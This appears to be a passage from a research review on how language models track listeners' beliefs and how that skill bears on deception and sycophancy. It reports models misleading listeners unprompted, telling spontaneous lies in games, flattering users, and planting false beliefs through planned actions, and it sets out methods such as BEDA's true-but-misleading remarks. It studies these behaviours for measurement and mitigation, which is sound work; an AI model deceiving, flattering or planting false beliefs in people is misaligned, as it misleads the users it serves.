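Abdulhai and colleagues proposed a measure that fits this argument, because it scores the listener's beliefs and not the truth of each sentence. They call it belief misalignment:

R = (1/n) · (‖φ − b_n‖₁ − ‖φ − b_0‖₁)

Here φ is a list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs about those facts are b_0 before the speaker's first utterance and b_n after the last of n utterances. The double bars add up the gaps between belief and fact. R is positive if the listener ended up further from the truth than they started, and negative if they ended up closer.

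Suppose a seller describes five features of a house in four utterances. The buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about each feature, so the gaps between belief and truth add up to 2.5. Afterwards the buyer is nearly right about three features, with gaps of 0.1, and badly wrong about two, with gaps of 0.9. The gaps now total 2.1, so R = (2.1 − 2.5)/4 = −0.1. The seller has misled the buyer about two features but scores slightly better than a seller who says nothing, because the buyer's beliefs about the other three improved by more in total.

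The formula also misses some omissions, because it detects causing a false belief much better than leaving one in place. If the user in the booking example was already certain that the room costs €120, "Your booking is ready" doesn't change that belief and scores zero.

Measuring deception requires an estimate of what the listener believes. The formal model assumes a naive listener who takes each stated feature to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and does not update on features the speaker leaves out. In the experiments, a separate language model reads the dialogue and the listener's private information and reports the listener's beliefs, so the accuracy of the deception measure is limited by how well that model tracks beliefs.

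Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues on a five-point scale, and belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings. The correlation was 0.74 for an older measure, which adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it, and 0.61 for a language model's count of false statements. With only 60 dialogues, the true correlation for belief misalignment could plausibly be from about 0.67 to 0.87, so its advantage over the older measure is uncertain.

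### How often models misled listeners

Abdulhai and colleagues had two language models talk to each other in four situations. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist encourages a patient to live healthily, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two negotiators divide a set of items. The researchers tested eight models as the speaker, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1.

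The paper reports that models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to. That figure matches the average of a simpler measure, in which a language model judges whether each utterance is deceptive. Average belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.41. If the rescaling is linear over the formula's full range, 0.5 means no change, and 0.41 means that listeners ended up slightly closer to the truth overall. It is therefore safer to use the scores to compare speakers than to measure how much any one of them deceived.

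The paper reports that models told to deceive became more deceptive, by as much as 31% over their baseline. It also reports differences of more than 0.6 between prompts for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the negotiation. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the effect is unclear, though its direction is not surprising. Telling models to get the best result lowered belief misalignment in the negotiation but could raise it where the goal was vaguer.

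Training models to follow instructions, which usually includes learning from human feedback, did not reliably reduce deception either. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's deception score fell from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task but rose from 0.37 to 0.49 in the house task. Llama-3.1-70B's score in the house task rose from 0.20 to 0.67. The seller in the house task has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and the trained models were probably better at playing that role.

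### Reducing deception by training

Abdulhai and colleagues used multi-turn reinforcement learning to make Llama-3.1-8B less deceptive as the house seller. After each whole conversation, a program computes belief misalignment, and training makes the kinds of utterance that led to low misalignment more likely. Scoring whole conversations matters because a misleading impression can build up over several remarks that are harmless on their own. They trained the model on 9,700 dialogue pairs and tested it on another 2,400. The table shows results in the house task.

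| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before any further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned and told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, best reinforcement learning result | 0.40 | 0.11 |

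Reinforcement learning reduced belief misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. The average task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues write that performance was not significantly hurt. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues halved belief misalignment and barely lowered the reward, so it may be the better choice for a developer who cares about both.

Training and testing used the same kind of estimate, so the model may have learned to score well on it without becoming less deceptive. Human ratings of the trained model's conversations would be a stronger check.

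This remedy uses training rather than prompting. It changes what the seller gains by misleading the buyer and is not meant to improve the seller's belief tracking. The only prompts in the comparison told models to be truthful, and they had opposite effects on Gemma and the large Llama model. Gemma's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, while Llama's rose from 0.67 to 0.75. A scaffold could in principle use the same estimate without training, by predicting what the user will believe after a draft reply and revising the draft if that belief is false. No study found so far has tested this.

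### The same skill serves a deceiver

A deceiver needs to track beliefs at least as well as an honest speaker. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites a 1983 argument by the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and a colleague that deception requires treating another person's false belief as a step in one's own plan. The overview also reports that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies in experiments by Thilo Hagendorff, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey, lists theory of mind among the abilities a model needs to deceive.

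The clearest experimental evidence comes from *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses one method for both misleading and cooperative dialogue. The system starts from a list of statements about the situation. Two small trained models read the dialogue and estimate whether each statement is true and whether the other party knows it. A program then picks a suitable statement, and an ordinary language model with fixed weights turns it into a remark.

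What counts as suitable depends on the kind of remark. Li and colleagues define two kinds for a speaker A who tells a listener B that E is the case:

- Adversarial: P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(B does not know E) ≥ 1 − ε
- Alignment: P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(B knows E) ≥ 1 − ε

P_A is the probability the speaker assigns, and ε is a small tolerance. In both cases the speaker must be confident that E is true, so the adversarial kind misleads with true statements. In the test of this kind, a keeper tries to make a burglar choose the wrong container. For instance, the keeper could truthfully mention that one box has a new lock so that the burglar expects valuables inside.

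In the booking example, an assistant that warns its user also meets the adversarial conditions, because it is confident that the price has risen and that the user doesn't know. An alignment remark would not mention the new price, since it is limited to what the assistant and user both already know. Warning and misleading involve the same belief estimates and differ only in the speaker's purpose.

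In the cooperative test, two models had to exchange information to work out which friend they had in common. The table shows success rates without estimated beliefs, with random beliefs, and with BEDA, in that order, for the base models that played both games.

| Base model | Misleading the burglar | Finding the mutual friend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.4 / 80.2 / 86.9% | 10.7 / 14.3 / 41.1% |
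| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 / 52.3 / 64.8% | 33.3 / 15.9 / 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2 / 80.9 / 92.7% | 55.7 / 41.1 / 64.1% |

BEDA made the keeper in the deceptive game more successful with all seven base models tested, by about 11 points on average. It improved cooperation with four of five models, and the average gain across all five was 9.3 points. Some of the gain in cooperation did not require belief estimates, since chain of thought alone raised GPT-3.5's success rate to 32.6%. Random beliefs substantially hurt the two Qwen models' performance in the cooperative game but not in the deceptive one, which suggests that cooperation depends more on getting the other party's beliefs right. Even so, a better belief estimator built for honest assistants can also be used by the keeper.

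### Planning to create a belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give someone a particular belief by acting, without saying anything to persuade them. The model receives a goal, such as making a person believe that an object is in one room when it is actually in another. It can move objects and direct people in and out of rooms.

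To give Sally a false belief about where her ball is, a model could put the ball in the basket while she watches, lead her out, and then move the ball to the box. It could give her a true belief by letting her stay while it moves the ball. In both cases, it has to keep track of what she sees.

Six models and a group of 40 people attempted 600 tasks, 440 of which involved at least one false belief. The models also got an ordinary version of every task, in which they read a story and answered questions about the resulting beliefs. The table gives success rates on the 440 false-belief tasks, calculated from the published counts.

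| Model | Creating the beliefs by acting | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 7.3% |

GPT-5 was the only model to do better than the human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but created the right beliefs in only a third of the tasks, so developers can't tell from a high score on a question-based benchmark how well a model can plant beliefs. If they check only such benchmarks, they could miss a large increase in that ability.

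Models did worse when the goal included creating a false belief. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth of those for true beliefs. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But models may have done worse because creating a false belief requires hiding something, and people found these tasks harder too. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and if the trend continued, stronger models would be about equally good at creating true and false beliefs.

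These results concern the models' ability to create false beliefs, not their inclination to do so. The task told the models to create them, and the characters did whatever they were told. Slater and colleagues point out that the same ability has honest uses, such as making sure a user knows that a friend's plane will be late.

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, argue that safety tests should measure theory of mind because deliberate deception of users or developers may depend on it. The open-weight models they tested became less accurate as the questions about minds got harder, and they conclude that none could yet carry out such deception. GPT-5's results are a reason not to extend this conclusion to frontier models.

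*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests favouring skills and tools that help honest communication more than dishonest communication, such as reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. A belief-tracking scaffold does not do this by itself, because it helps a dishonest seller as much as an honest one.

Evidence on reasoning is also mixed. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models were more likely to recommend honesty when they reasoned first, and that longer reasoning strengthened the effect. Rewording the question or sampling another answer also reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. By contrast, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* found spontaneous lies only in models that reasoned first. Models gave recommendations in the first study, but in the second they played a game that lying could help them win. More reasoning may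 lead a model to the answer that sounds right when it has nothing at stake, but to a lie when lying would help it. Neither study varied belief tracking separately from reasoning.

### White lies

A white lie is deception for a kind reason, such as telling a host that a bad meal was delicious. The definition of non-deception used in this subject makes no exception for kindness, but a model that helps people with their relationships needs to recognise white lies.

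*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 conversations with about 6,700 questions. In one conversation, while Pearl is away, Jamey says that he prefers casual restaurants to expensive ones. Pearl comes back and suggests a new Italian restaurant, and Jamey tells her that he has to work. Models have to say whether that is true and why he said it. They also have to say who knows what, who could tell that Jamey is lying, and what he must believe about Pearl's knowledge for the lie to make sense.

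People scored above 85% on every type of question, but even the best of the nine models both recognised the lie and identified the motive in fewer than half of the cases. DeepSeek-V3 recognised 79% of the lies when the conversation contained a fact that contradicted them, but only 35% when the conversation never stated the truth. It scored 75% on motives with answer options and between 26% and 36% without them, depending on the grading method. Chain of thought helped some models and hurt others.

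In an appendix, Liu and colleagues tried the Shoes-of-Others sentence on GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.9% on belief questions but fell from 60.6% to 59.4% on questions about what the liar must believe about the other person. Both changes are small, and this was presumably the weaker version of the method, which puts the sentence in the prompt. Still, the result suggests that a prompt can slightly improve belief tracking without improving a model's understanding of lies.

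Liu and colleagues ask whether it would be desirable at all for models to tell white lies, and do not argue that they should. A model that inferred exactly what its user hoped to hear about a poem could use that to tell a more convincing white lie, or to say something true and kind instead.

### When the model adopts the user's mistake

Perspective-taking prompts can also make the model adopt the user's false belief along with the user's point of view. SimToM's second prompt tells the model that it is the person in question and gives it only what that person knows. In the booking example, the model would then say that the room costs €120. This correctly predicts what the user thinks, but it would confirm the error if the assistant sent it as a reply. A scaffold for assistants therefore has to use the filtered text only to predict the user's belief, and write the reply from the full record.

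Indirect evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people and gave them to models as context. User profiles stored in memory were associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable answers, including one of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also reflected users' viewpoints more, but only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately from the context. However, a model that understands what a user thinks can still disagree.

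*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that every model tested was less sycophantic when the prompt attributed a wrong opinion to someone else than when it stated the opinion in the first person. This held whatever level of expertise the prompt claimed for the person holding the opinion. It agrees with the KaBLE finding that models handle other people's false beliefs better than the user's own. In a scaffold, asking the model "What does the user believe about the price?" may therefore work better than telling it that it is the user, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

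*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open-weight models with eight versions of the same prompts. Some of the prompts came from people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and others contained unsupported assumptions. Asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more likely to side with the user. Telling the models to judge independently instead of following the user's perspective tended to reduce this. No version told the models to adopt the user's perspective, so the study only indirectly supports the worry that doing so would make them side with the user more.

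### The closest thing to a direct test

A direct test would apply a perspective filter, a belief graph or a state trace to a model's own conversation with a user, then measure whether the user is misled less often. No study found so far does this. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a benchmark called SYCON Bench.

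In one part of SYCON Bench, a user asks one of 200 questions that take something false for granted. The model should correct the false assumption, although the user never states it as a belief. Over four more turns, the user expresses doubt, repeats the claim with more confidence, offers personal experience and questions the model's answer. In another part, the model has to defend an assigned side in a debate while the user keeps saying they disagree. The score is the average number of turns, out of five, for which the model holds its position. GPT-4o judges when a model has given in.

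One of the prompts asks the model to reason as a person called Andrew. The idea comes from research on people who talk about themselves in the third person to gain distance from a situation. The table compares this prompt with an ordinary prompt and a prompt that encourages independent thinking, for six of the 11 models that received all three.

| Model | Debate | False assumption in the question |
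|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 / 1.10 / 4.02 | 1.93 / 1.83 / 1.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 4.85 / 4.49 / 4.82 | 1.90 / 2.06 / 1.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 / 3.27 / 4.40 | 2.88 / 3.28 / 2.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 / 3.91 / 4.83 | 3.21 / 3.30 / 3.42 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 / 4.90 / 4.83 | 2.92 / 3.25 / 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 / 4.59 / 4.74 | 2.92 / 3.08 / 3.43 |

The paper's headline result, a 63.8% reduction in sycophancy, comes from the debates. It matches the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which held its position for 3.19 more turns out of five. But the side a model takes in a debate is arbitrary, so holding it shows firmness more than honesty.

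Correcting a false assumption is much closer to not misleading the user, but the Andrew prompt had no consistent effect on it. Five of the 11 models held out longer with the Andrew prompt than with the ordinary prompt, and six gave in sooner, though in four cases the difference was only 0.01 turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held out about half a turn longer. The Andrew prompt did worse than the prompt for independent thinking with nine of the 11 models.

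The Andrew prompt also has little to do with tracking beliefs, because it distances the model from the user without directing it to consider what the user thinks. One observation from Hong and colleagues does favour a link. Reasoning models generally did better than others, but they often failed when they focused on logical exposition and didn't address the belief behind the user's question. A prompt that makes the model state that belief first might help, and SYCON Bench could be used to test this.

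A fuller experiment would test the same model with and without a belief-tracking scaffold in situations like the changed price, sometimes with neutral instructions and sometimes with a reward for completing the sale. Researchers would ask users what they believe instead of relying on another model's estimate. If both sides of the argument are right, the scaffold should reduce users' false beliefs under neutral instructions and increase them when the model gains by hiding the price.
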